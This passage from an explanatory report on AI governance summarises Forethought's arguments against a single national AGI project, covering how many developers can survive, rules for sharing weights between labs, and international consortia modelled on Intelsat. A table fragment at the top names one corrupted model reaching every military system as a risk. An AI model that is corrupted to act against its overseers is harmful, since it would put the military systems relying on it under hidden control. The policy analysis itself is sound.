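| Several military suppliers | One corrupted model reaching every system | A national project has replaced the other suppliers |

A monopoly would follow any of these rules only as long as someone could force it to, whereas a lab in a competitive market has to sell access and respond to its rivals to survive. Forethought had seen no plan that would stop a powerful project from ignoring its checks, and Congress would need to put those checks in place before the project became powerful.

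### Alternatives to a single project

Some supporters of a national project say one is coming anyway, so people should work on designing a good one. They expect training to become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought replies that two can survive if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. For example, if training cost $100 billion and the market was worth $250 billion, two equal competitors would each earn $125 billion, enough to cover their costs. Forethought also says the government can meet its security needs through contracts and partnerships.

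The closest alternative is to keep several labs but require a public body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. To stop one lab from pulling too far ahead, the government could make the leader offer cheap access to models slightly behind its best. Forethought's stricter version would make the leader sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) used for its best model. This would keep power divided, but each sale would create another copy that spies could steal.

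Governments could also build AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) compares ways to do this, including a project led by the United Nations and a coalition led by the United States. One model is Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964 and owned by its members, with the United States holding a majority of shares at first. It treated satellites as commercial infrastructure, not as weapons. A similar AGI project would give allies a stake and a vote, and might frighten other countries less than an American military programme. But if it left out China, it could provoke much the same response as a military programme.
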